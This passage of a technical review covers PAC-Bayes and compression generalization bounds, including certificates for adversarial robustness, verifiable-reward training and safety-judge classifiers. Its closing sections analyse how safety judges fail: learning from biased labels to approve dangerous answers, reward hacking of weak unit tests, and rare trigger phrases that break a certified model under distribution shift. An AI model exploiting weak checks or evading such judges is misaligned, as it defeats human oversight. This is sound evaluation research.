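They first compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, each with about 500,000 weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because nearby pixels are related and an object can appear anywhere. The convolutional network had the lower certificate, in line with its better performance in practice. When they shuffled the pixels, it became much harder to compress and its certificate rose above that of the fully connected network. The fully connected network's certificate barely changed, as one would expect if every image was shuffled the same way, because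 a fully connected network doesn't use the pixels' positions.

Shuffling the labels instead raised every certificate to 100% error. This result is less informative than the others, because any valid bound must be at least 90% for random labels in ten categories. With shuffled pixels, a valid bound could still rank the two architectures incorrectly.

They also compared two residual networks with 1.45 million weights each, one with eightfold rotational symmetry built into its architecture. The symmetric network was more compressible and had the lower certificate on 12,000 randomly rotated digits, but its advantage disappeared on ordinary upright digits.

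Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, proved a related result. Take any network f and replace it with f°, whose output is the average of f's outputs over all rotations of the input. Different networks can have the same average, so averaging can only bring two distributions over networks closer together:

KL(Q°‖P°) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

Adding rotated copies of the training images, a more common approach, leaves the KL term unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover networks with symmetric layers like the one Lotfi and colleagues used, but it suggests why symmetry helps only on suitable data. Averaging never increases the KL term, but it raises the training error if the correct label depends on orientation, as it does for a 6 and a 9.

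Lotfi and colleagues also compared stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, with full-batch training, which uses all the examples at every step. Many researchers think the noise from random batches steers networks towards solutions that generalize.

| Task and network | Certificate, stochastic | Certificate, full-batch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.55% | 11.20% |
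| MNIST after pretraining on house numbers, LeNet-5 | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2% | 61.4% |

They concluded that the noise may help but is not needed to understand why networks generalize well. The first three rows support this, but the gap of 3.2 points in the last row is larger than the variation of about half a point that they found when they repeated their calculations. The 61.4% figure was also the best of three full-batch runs with different penalties on large weights. All of these networks trained inside a random subspace, which may restrict the solutions so much that the noise has little further effect.

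The researchers also reproduced double descent, in which test error falls as networks get wider, then rises, then falls again. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels randomized and the subspace fixed at 35,000 dimensions, the certified bound on test error followed a similar curve. But the bound stayed between about 85% and 90%, and the researchers expected it to rise again for still wider networks.

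### The probability of fitting the data by chance

The size of a compressed file depends on the code that someone designed. In 2020, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis proposed a measure of complexity that depends only on the architecture, the distribution of its initial weights and the training data. Their prior is the distribution over functions that results from drawing the weights at random. Their posterior is the same distribution restricted to functions that fit every training label. If V is the probability that a randomly initialized network fits them all, the KL divergence is ln(1/V), and the kl form of the bound gives a certificate of

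1 − exp( −[ ln(1/V) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ).

V can be extremely small without making the bound vacuous. With 10,000 examples and V = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, the certificate is 9.6% at δ = 0.05. The bound also gives the right result for random labels, where the certificate typically can't be much below 50%. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign two labels to n examples, and their probabilities add up to 1, so V is 2⁻ⁿ on average and can't be much larger for a typical random labelling.

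This bound attributes generalization to the architecture's bias toward certain functions, which random weights produce far more often than others and which happen to match real labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis couldn't measure V directly because it is so small. They estimated it from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that very wide random networks approach and that is easier to work with. The resulting bounds followed the test error when they changed the dataset, the architecture and the number of examples.

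Because of these approximations, the results are estimates rather than certificates. The bound also assumes that training picks each function that fits the data with probability proportional to its prior probability. If gradient descent favours some of these functions more than the prior does, the bound doesn't reflect this, so it can't explain differences between training algorithms. Bernstein similarly criticizes PAC-Bayes guarantees in general for controlling the average risk of many networks without identifying which one generalizes best.

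Wilson uses the same kind of bias to argue that deep learning needs no new theory of generalization. He says a good learner combines a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. For example, a very high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term can fit pure noise, but it still produces a sensible curve on structured data. The behavior seen in the random-label experiment would therefore not be peculiar to neural networks. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are consistent with this view, because they are informative when a simple function fits the data and vacuous when only a complicated one does.

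Wilson added a penalty to give the polynomial a preference for simplicity, whereas a neural network's preference has to come from its architecture and training. The evidence for that preference is mostly experiments like those above. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection also remains, since we still need an explanation of why real data suit this preference.

### A network that generalizes without a small bound

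Nagarajan and Kolter argue that uniform convergence bounds may be unable to explain generalization. These bounds limit the difference between training error and risk for every predictor in a set at once. The finite-class bound is an example, and PAC-Bayes bounds are closely related because they hold for all posteriors at once.

In one experiment, five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer were trained on handwritten digits. The weights were updated after every example until the network classified 99% of the training set correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights rose in proportion to at least n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error by about 70% and make the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds grew more slowly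 when the networks were trained on larger batches.

The distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. In PAC-Bayes bounds with a prior centred on the initial weights, part of the KL divergence is proportional to the square of this distance. If the variance stays fixed, this part grows at least as fast as n^0.8, so the square-root margin shrinks no faster than n^(−0.1). With 16 times as much data, the margin would fall by at most a quarter.

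Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which they could prove that uniform convergence fails. Each input consists of a signal, which points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1, and D dimensions of random noise, with D much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on each example. Its signal weights then point in the right direction, and its noise weights equal the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

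On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the output in the correct direction. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain that example's noise vector. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, each output becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong even though it has almost no risk.

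This defeats uniform convergence because the reversed set S′ is exactly as probable as the original set S. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that even a bound restricted to the classifiers that this algorithm actually produces, all with a risk of at most ε, has to allow a gap of at least 1 − ε. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous too, and the kl form of the theorem makes the reason visible. Let Q be a posterior so narrow that it behaves like the trained classifier, with a risk of ε. Its error is 100% on S′, and the theorem applies to S′ as it does to any other sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

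[ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ≥ kl(1‖ε) = ln(1/ε).

On the original sample S, Q makes no errors, so its certificate is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the left side of this inequality. The certificate is therefore at least 1 − ε. If the true risk is 1%, the certificate is at least 99%, whichever prior we fixed beforehand.

Setting the noise weights to zero gives a different classifier with only a few parameters, low error and a good bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that a bound on this modified classifier wouldn't fully explain why the original generalizes. They conjecture that real networks are similar, with a simple overall decision boundary and many small irregularities around the training data. Compression or added noise might give good bounds by removing the irregularities. In an experiment with a two-layer ReLU network and data on two concentric spheres, they moved each training point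 to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although its test error kept falling as the training set grew.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that such a modified classifier can be part of the explanation. For a trained network h and a surrogate g, the gap between risk and training error splits into three differences:

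R(h) − r(h) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − r(g)] + [r(g) − r(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle difference, which concerns the surrogate. Negrea and colleagues apply this to linear regression with more parameters than examples, where their surrogate is the predictor that training would have produced if the labels had no noise. In a classification problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they obtain a surrogate by retraining on partly redrawn data.

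The reply works for the linear classifier above. The surrogate without noise weights has a good bound, and the standard deviation of 32√(n/D) shows that the noise weights rarely change a prediction on new inputs. But that calculation requires knowing how the noise is distributed. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for photographs or text, so Bazinet and colleagues had to measure the disagreement between network and surrogate on fresh inputs. Negrea and colleagues describe their approach as dividing generalization into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not.

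These examples are consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem concerns what can be learned in general, whereas the puzzle is why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

### A simple problem beyond PAC-Bayes

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail on an even simpler problem. The inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label is −1 up to some threshold and +1 above it. Any algorithm that picks a threshold consistent with the examples gets an error below 25% with 99% confidence from fewer than 50 examples, however many numbers there are. PAC-Bayes can't prove this for every distribution. For any learning algorithm and any value, however large, there is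 a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the algorithm's error exceeds 25% or its KL divergence exceeds that value. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The posterior's predictions have to change from −1 to +1 somewhere between the examples, and the location depends on exactly which numbers were in the sample. If there are enough possible numbers, no single prior can give a reasonable probability to all these locations. An algorithm could avoid this by considering only a coarse grid of thresholds, but it would then fail on a distribution whose inputs all lie between two grid points.

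According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), one objection was that Livni and Moran had not used the tightest available bound. They responded that even Seeger's bound, an early version of the kl form, can fail.

Two features of the theorem limit what it means for neural networks. First, the bad distribution depends on the algorithm. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can choose 100 thresholds so that every possible threshold disagrees with one of them on at most about 0.5% of inputs. A uniform prior over these 100 then gives a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Second, the proven effect grows very slowly. The number of examples needed for an informative bound grows at least as fast as the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm of a number before the result is at most 1. For 10⁸⁰, the iterated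 logarithm is 5.

A different kind of prior avoids the problem. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) pair each training example with one from an imagined second sample of the same size, called a ghost sample. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair was used for training. For a class of VC dimension d and n training examples, a suitable learning algorithm has a divergence of at most about d ln(2n). Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so with 1,000 examples the divergence is at most about 7.6 nats.

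For neural networks, however, a limit based on the VC dimension is as vacuous as the classical bounds. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) also describes convex learning problems in which gradient descent succeeds but both ordinary and ghost-sample bounds fail. In these problems the posterior is the final weights plus Gaussian noise, as is usual for neural networks.

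These results rule out a PAC-Bayes explanation that works for every algorithm and every distribution. A narrower explanation could still hold for digits or photographs, where existing certificates prove that the divergence can be small enough for a non-vacuous bound.

### Ranking networks by their complexity

A measure of complexity might explain why some networks generalize better than others. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied settings such as width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and trained the networks to the same training loss. They checked whether networks with higher complexity had a larger gap between training and test error. Many measures based on the size of the weights did poorly, and some ranked the networks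 in the wrong order. Measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how much noise the weights can tolerate, were among the best.

The study compared rankings, not the numerical values of the bounds, so these measures were not certificates. An average correlation can also hide failures. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Alexandre Drouin and colleagues argued that a measure that explains generalization should predict the direction of change whichever setting we vary. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case instead of its average, and found that none did better than chance.

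Certificates can also rank networks poorly by risk, as Dziugaite and Roy's did for their digit classifiers, because the theorem allows the gap between certificate and risk to vary between networks.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and colleagues proved that some of this looseness is unavoidable. For networks that can fit many more labels than the sample contains, a bound that depends only on the training sample and the learned network can't be close to the true risk for all algorithms and distributions. A simplified version of the argument compares two situations with the same sample and network. In the first, the network's predictions are correct everywhere, so the risk is 0. In the second, they are correct on the sample but all other labels are random, so the risk is close to 50%. The bound has the same value in both situations,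 so it must be off by about 25 percentage points or more in at least one of them.

Letting the bound depend on the learning algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues showed that if an algorithm learns well on certain distributions, there are others on which no such bound is tight for that algorithm. A bound that is tight in practice must therefore assume something about the data.

This assumption enters PAC-Bayes bounds through the prior, which affects how low a certificate is but not whether it is valid. Gastpar and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't invalidate the certificates, but it does mean that an explanation of generalization must include a fact about the world, such as that the labels of ordinary photographs follow patterns that common architectures can represent concisely. Lotfi and colleagues accept this, and found that a compressed network plus the information needed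 to correct its errors could encode the CIFAR-10 training labels in 8.6 KB instead of 20.3 KB.

### Larger models and the missing converse

The compression bounds of 2022 were lowest for small networks, although larger networks usually do better in practice. But Lotfi and colleagues noted that the shortest encoding of the labels, including the bits needed to correct errors, came from larger networks than the lowest bound did. They suspected that a better code would show larger networks to be more compressible.

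Experiments with requential coding confirmed this for language models in 2026. This removes one of the clearest conflicts between compression bounds and practice, and shows that the earlier ranking reflected the code more than the networks. The results on shuffled pixels and rotated digits may also depend on the compression method, since each came from a single one. Repeating those experiments with a requential code would show whether they do.

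Even with a perfect code, the argument would show only that a network with few training errors and a short description has to generalize. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim the converse, that networks that generalize have short descriptions, and it is false in general. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, the inequality above applies to every code fixed in advance. If the trained classifier has a risk of 1%, it needs a description of about log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per training example, and at that length its certificate is 99%. It generalizes well because a much simpler classifier makes almost the same predictions on new inputs. Ordinary networks may also be close to simple ones in this sense, but that is an empirical question, and the compressed networks found so far for CIFAR-10 make many more errors than the networks whose generalization is in question.

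## Certifying rewards, robustness and safety judgements

Since the PAC-Bayes theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, researchers have also used it to certify how often a classifier fails under attack, how often a language model's answers pass an automatic check, and how often a safety judge agrees with human labels.

### Errors under attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. The adversarial loss on an image is 1 if the network mislabels any version of it whose pixel values are within Euclidean distance R of the original. Computing this loss exactly would mean searching a continuous set with thousands of dimensions, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes as intractable for modern networks. Counting the successes of a known attack does not give a certificate, because a better attack might succeed more often.

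Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, replaced the adversarial loss with a larger one that they could compute. They used randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label appears with probability p, which is above 1/2. Altering the image by a distance R shifts the noisy images by R/σ standard deviations, which can lower p only by a known amount. No alteration shorter than

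σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The robust loss is 0 if the smoothed label is correct and the certified radius is at least R, and 1 otherwise, even if no attack would succeed. It is therefore never lower than the adversarial loss, so a certified upper bound on it also bounds the loss under every attack of size R, including attacks not yet invented.

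These were the first non-vacuous certificates for adversarial error. They covered a digit classifier with 4.8 million weights and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 41 million, and the certified values were only slightly higher than the robust loss on test images. But they hold only for stochastic networks and for alterations measured by Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, training with a random prior did no better than guessing, so the method needed a learned prior. Training and certifying the network took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

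*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) extends the approach to a majority vote over both the weights and the input noise, which gives a fixed answer. The bound depends on the spectral norm of each layer, the most that its weight matrix can stretch an input. Mustafa and colleagues note that earlier adversarial bounds based on products of these norms are vacuous for modern networks. Jin and colleagues used their bound mainly to motivate a training penalty that improves robustness.

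*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) gives PAC-Bayes certificates for ordinary and adversarial risk in a much simpler model. The difficult search isn't needed for linear models, because altering the input by size R can change the output by at most R times the length of the weight vector.

### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers a prompt and a program scores the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests on code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights trained this way. Since a high reward is good, the bounds are lower limits on the expected reward.

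A language model normally chooses each token at random, so the same prompt can earn a reward of 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next. The distribution of answers also depends on the model, whereas the theorem needs examples from a distribution that is the same for all models. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, every token in the vocabulary gets an independent random number, −ln(−ln u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The model divides each token's score by the sampling temperature, adds the token's random number, and picks the token with the highest total.

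This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, their scores differ by ln 4. The second token wins only if its random number exceeds the first token's by more than ln 4, which happens 20% of the time. Once we fix the random numbers, each model gives one answer to each prompt. A prompt together with its random numbers is then an ordinary example, so the compression bound applies.

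The argument also covers a model that queries a database over several turns, as long as the same query always gets the same reply. It does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time. The trick is convenient but not essential for a finished model, because one could instead sample fresh answers after training and estimate the average reward from them, much as Dziugaite and Roy estimated the training error of a stochastic network.

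The bound depends on the length of the file that describes the trained model, so Zhu and colleagues needed a very small change to the original model. They first trained a teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights, with a standard LoRA adaptor of rank 64. An adaptor is the set of changes that fine-tuning makes to a frozen model. They then trained a student with a much smaller adaptor, TinyLoRA, which learns only a few numbers for each weight matrix and uses them to combine fixed random matrices. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's token probabilities served as the training signal.

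The teacher can be any size, because it is used only in the search for a student, and that search adds no bits to the student's description. The decoder rebuilds the student from its 3,984 learned numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the model. Zhu and colleagues rounded these numbers to five levels and could then describe a student in 3,426 to 7,987 bits. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small adaptor directly by reinforcement learning lowered the guarantees by 15% on average.

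For a reward of 0 or 1, the guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k)·√( (ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ + ln(3/δ)) / 2m ) + √( ln(3/δ) / 2m₀ ),

where ℓ is the file length in bits, m is the number of training prompts and k is the number of answers per prompt. The last term is there because they measured accuracy on only m₀ = 4,096 randomly chosen prompts, with 64 answers to each. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives these margins:

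| Task | Training prompts | File length in bits | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This is why the guarantees are within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy. They also exceed the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. Part of that improvement may come from learning the required format. The general-knowledge checker, for instance, accepts an answer only inside a particular marker.

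A held-out test would have given a much tighter bound. With 4,096 prompts set aside, less than 1% of the data for each task, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 points, and the test could certify the more accurate teacher. Holding out these prompts would have had almost no effect on training, because each run used only 200 batches of 64 prompts, or 12,800 in all. Most of the prompts counted in the bound were therefore never used in training.

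### Prompts as short descriptions

We can also adapt a language model by keeping its weights fixed and searching for a good prompt. The probability that a language model gives to a prompt's text is a natural prior, so the prompt's KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that probability. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues used this prior to get bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image classification, where data were plentiful.

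*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) computes PAC-Bayes bounds for prompts that detect hate speech in online comments, using at most 160 examples. The language model is first given a short description of the task, which makes suitable prompts more probable. Optimizing the bound produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a complexity term of only 17.4 nats. It had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a published bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A longer prompt optimized for accuracy had a complexity term of 83 nats and a vacuous bound.

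The published figures appear to include only half of the last term in the formula that Madras and colleagues state. The full formula would give 61% for the short prompt. However, the kl form gives 37% with the same numbers, so the prompt still has a certificate below 46.8%.

### Certifying a safety judge

A safety judge is a language model that classifies another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues treat each prompt and its response as one example. The prompts come from a fixed distribution and the responses from a fixed generator, which can be one model or a mixture of several. With zero-one loss, the judge's risk is the probability that its verdict on a new pair differs from the ground-truth label.

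They also certify the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the label, coded as 0 or 1. If an output is unsafe, a judge that predicts this with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.01, and one that predicts it with probability 0.1 has a loss of 0.81. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

Their main experiments used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 (one and eight billion weights) and three of Qwen3Guard (0.6, four and eight billion) as judges. They fine-tuned each judge on four public benchmarks and computed the certificates on the same training examples. Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, gave the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss. The ranges below cover the five judges and use the zero-one loss at 95% confidence.

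| Benchmark | Examples | What the label judges | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | response | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | prompt only | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | prompt and response | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | response | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

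Standard LoRA's certificate was 100% in every case, although its test error was always lower. On BeaverTails, its adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. The shortest description used 2.7 bits per training example, which would give a certificate of about 85% even for a judge with no training errors.

LoRA-GT is a version of TinyLoRA in which all the weight matrices in a layer share the same learned numbers. The smallest version for the eight-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 learns one number for each of 32 layers and rounds it to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. These numbers take two bits each, or 64 bits in total. Lamb and colleagues use one 16-bit scale for the whole model instead of one per layer, which shortens the description from 576 bits to 80.

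To see what this does to the certificate, suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of the 792 Egida examples. Making the 80-bit description self-delimiting brings it to 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. At δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is 7.0, so the right side of the kl bound is

(63.1 + 7.0) / 792 = 0.0885.

Inverting the bound gives a certificate of 39.6%. The published figure for this judge is 38.2%, which includes a few extra bits for the random seed and the choice of settings. With the 576-bit description and the same training error, the certificate would be about 70%. On BeaverTails, the 80-bit description adds less than one percentage point to a training error of 20%, so almost all of the certificate comes from the judge's training mistakes.

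The Brier certificates on Egida range from 0.307 to 0.337, above the 0.25 that a judge would get by always predicting 50%, so they are less useful than they look. On BeaverTails, the certificates range from 0.129 to 0.160.

Lamb and colleagues conclude that the certificate depends more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the judge. This follows largely from the method, which treats the original judge as part of the decoder, so it adds no bits. As with any pretrained starting point, the certificates are invalid if the original judge was trained on the benchmark examples. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap, but it is possible because the benchmarks are public.

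### The comparison with held-out validation

The argument for certifying on the training data is that labelled safety data are scarce. Lamb and colleagues tested this argument by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples and computing a Chernoff test bound on the held-out examples. The PAC-Bayes bound was tighter when the held-out share was small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The test bound became the tighter of the two when about 10% of the examples were held out on the two smallest benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

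Ten percent of Egida is 79 examples, and 0.1% is less than one. PAC-Bayes therefore has a clear advantage only over very small test sets, as in the earlier comparisons on small datasets.

The existing test sets can also certify the standard LoRA judges, which have no useful PAC-Bayes certificate. On Egida, the best standard judge was wrong on 8.7% of 196 test examples. After correcting for the choice among six configurations, the Chernoff bound on its error rate is about 16%, less than half of the best PAC-Bayes certificate. On BeaverTails, with 33,396 test examples, the same calculation gives about 14.6% for the best standard judge, compared with 16.9% for the best LoRA-GT judge. Deploying the LoRA-GT judge to get a certificate computed on the training data would therefore mean accepting a higher error rate and a weaker guarantee.

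Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound can't explain why one adaptation generalizes better than another, but that explanation isn't needed to decide whether to rely on a judge. When they chose a LoRA-GT configuration for the smaller Llama Guard by the lowest certificate, the average test error was 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they chose by the lowest error on a 10% validation set.

An unadapted judge would be a useful baseline. Because it was not trained on the benchmark, all 792 Egida examples can be used to test it, and Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 points. Fine-tuning improves the certificate only if it lowers the error by more than it widens the margin.

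### How rare a failure the data can rule out

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes at all on the 300,567 BeaverTails examples. If these are held-out data, the exact binomial bound is about ln(1/δ)/n, or

3.00 / 300,567 ≈ 1 in 100,000.

If the judge was trained on the same examples with an 80-bit adaptor, the numerator becomes 63.1 + 10.0 = 73.1, and the certificate is about 1 in 4,000. A system that handles a million outputs a day could meet the first limit with 10 mistakes a day and the second with about 240.

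A better proof can't improve on the test bound without further assumptions. A judge that fails once in 100,000 outputs has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on about 300,000 examples, so we can't rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence even if we observe no mistakes. Certifying a rate of one in a million requires about three million independent, correctly labelled examples with no failures, and one in a billion requires about three billion.

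These limits are a problem for safety because the worst failures may be very rare. A certificate of 16.9% permits up to 169,000 mistakes per million outputs and doesn't restrict how serious they are.

### Severity and missed detections

The zero-one loss treats every mistake as equally bad. We could instead give the worst mistakes a loss of 1 and others a loss in proportion to their harm. Suppose a routine mistake gets a loss of 0.001. If the judge with the 80-bit adaptor has no losses on BeaverTails, its certificate is still about 0.00024. The judge could therefore still make one worst-case mistake in every 4,100 outputs, or routine mistakes on 24% of outputs. Weighting makes the certificate measure harm, but it doesn't make rare worst-case mistakes easier to rule out.

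An overall error rate also combines false negatives, where the judge approves an unsafe output, with false positives, where it blocks a safe one. If half of the outputs are unsafe, a judge with an error rate of 16.9% could miss a third of them. If only a tenth are unsafe, it could miss them all. In a deployment where 1% of outputs are unsafe, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 1%.

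The Brier certificate gives some protection against confident misses. If the judge gives an unsafe output less than a 10% chance of being unsafe, the loss is above 0.81. The best BeaverTails certificate, 0.129, therefore limits such cases to about 16% of all outputs. But this limit is again useless if less than about 16% of outputs are unsafe.

A more direct approach is to compute a separate certificate on the unsafe examples. The sample is then much smaller, about 3,000 examples if 1% of 300,567 are unsafe. If a judge catches every one, the test bound on its miss rate is 0.1%. If it also uses an 80-bit adaptor trained on the same data, the PAC-Bayes certificate on its miss rate is 2.3%. Certifying the false-positive rate as well requires dividing δ between the two certificates.

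One could collect more unsafe examples by writing attacks or searching for suspicious conversations. These examples help find failures, but a certificate based on them covers the distribution the collection method produces, which may differ from the distribution of unsafe outputs users will encounter.

### Errors in the labels

The certificates bound how often a judge disagrees with the labels, some of which may be wrong. A judge's true error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error rate. If 5% of the BeaverTails labels were wrong, the guarantee of 16.9% would weaken to 21.9%. Experts could re-examine a random sample to estimate the label error rate, but this would only estimate how often they disagree with the original annotators.

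The benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. Egida uses the majority vote of five annotators, so a three-to-two decision counts as much as a unanimous one. OpenAI Moderation counts a prompt as unsafe if it has any of eight flags. Aegis counts a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is, so a judge can get some verdicts right without considering the response. A low error rate under one definition therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate under another.

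Annotators' consistent mistakes are harder to detect than their random ones. If annotators regularly approve persuasive but dangerous answers, a judge trained on their labels can learn to approve such answers too, and its certificate will improve. The same applies to automatic rewards. A program can pass its unit tests and still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover, so a model that has learned to exploit weak tests can have a high certified reward.

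## When deployment differs from the sample

A certificate bounds the risk under the distribution that produced the sample. The PAC-Bayes proof uses the i.i.d. assumption when it averages over samples for a fixed predictor, and it involves no other distribution. If the input distribution changes after deployment, the certificate still applies to the old distribution, but it doesn't bound the risk under the new one unless we know something about how the two are related.

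For a safety judge, many routine decisions amount to such a change. Lamb and colleagues list changes to the generator, its decoding settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the mix of prompts. If a company updated its chatbot every month, the judge's certificate would soon apply only to an older version. Certificates can still cover hostile inputs. The Egida benchmark consists of attempts to get around a model's safety training, and its certificates cover new attempts from the same source.

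### Two corrections

Let D be the old distribution and D′ the new one, and write R′(h) for the risk under D′. The total variation distance, TV(D, D′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. One such event is that h makes an error, so

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + TV(D, D′).

If a kind of conversation that was absent from the sample comes to make up 2% of a judge's traffic, and the rest stays the same, the distance is 0.02. A certificate of 16.9% then rises to 18.9%.

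The other correction multiplies the risk. Suppose that no example is more than W times as likely under D′ as under D. Then

R′(h) = Σ D′(x)·loss(x) = Σ D(x)·[D′(x)/D(x)]·loss(x) ≤ W·R(h).

Lamb and colleagues' most compact adaptors had certificates of 16.9% to 22.6% on BeaverTails. With W = 5, these become 84.5% and 113%. The second is vacuous, and the first is worse than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. Even the lowest certificate stays below 50% only if W is less than 3. A W of 5 is not extreme, since W is at least 5 if requests about one subject grow from 1% to 5% of the traffic. Much smaller certificates remain informative after the same multiplication, since 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 20,000.

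Either correction requires an upper limit on TV or W, but lower limits are easier to get from data. For example, if 30% of deployed prompts but only 5% of benchmark prompts are longer than 1,000 words, TV is at least 0.25 and W is at least 6. Finding no such difference doesn't prove that the distributions are close, because they may differ in a feature nobody checked. We also can't compare how often each text occurs in the two samples, because hardly any long text occurs twice.

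### A rare input that becomes common

A model might fail whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase and never otherwise. If the phrase has a probability of one in a million under D, the model's risk is one in a million. A sample of 300,567 examples, the size of BeaverTails, has a 74% chance of not containing the phrase. In that case the model gets the same certificate as one that never fails, and the certificate is correct.

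If users then put the phrase in every prompt, the model fails every time, though the certificate is still valid for D. TV is 0.999999 and W is a million, so both corrections give exactly 100%. This matches the actual failure rate, so neither formula can be improved without further information about the model or the shift. Smaller changes with no malicious intent can also raise the failure rate sharply. If a new product feature inserts the phrase into a tenth of all prompts, the failure rate is 10%, or 100,000 times the old one.

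More data would make such a phrase easier to catch but would not remove the problem. As calculated in the previous section, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million examples without a failure, and the model could still fail on another phrase that appears in one in ten million inputs. Someone looking for failures can choose the inputs, so the risk depends on whether such a phrase exists and how hard it is to find, and an average over D doesn't measure either.

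### Unlabelled examples from the new distribution
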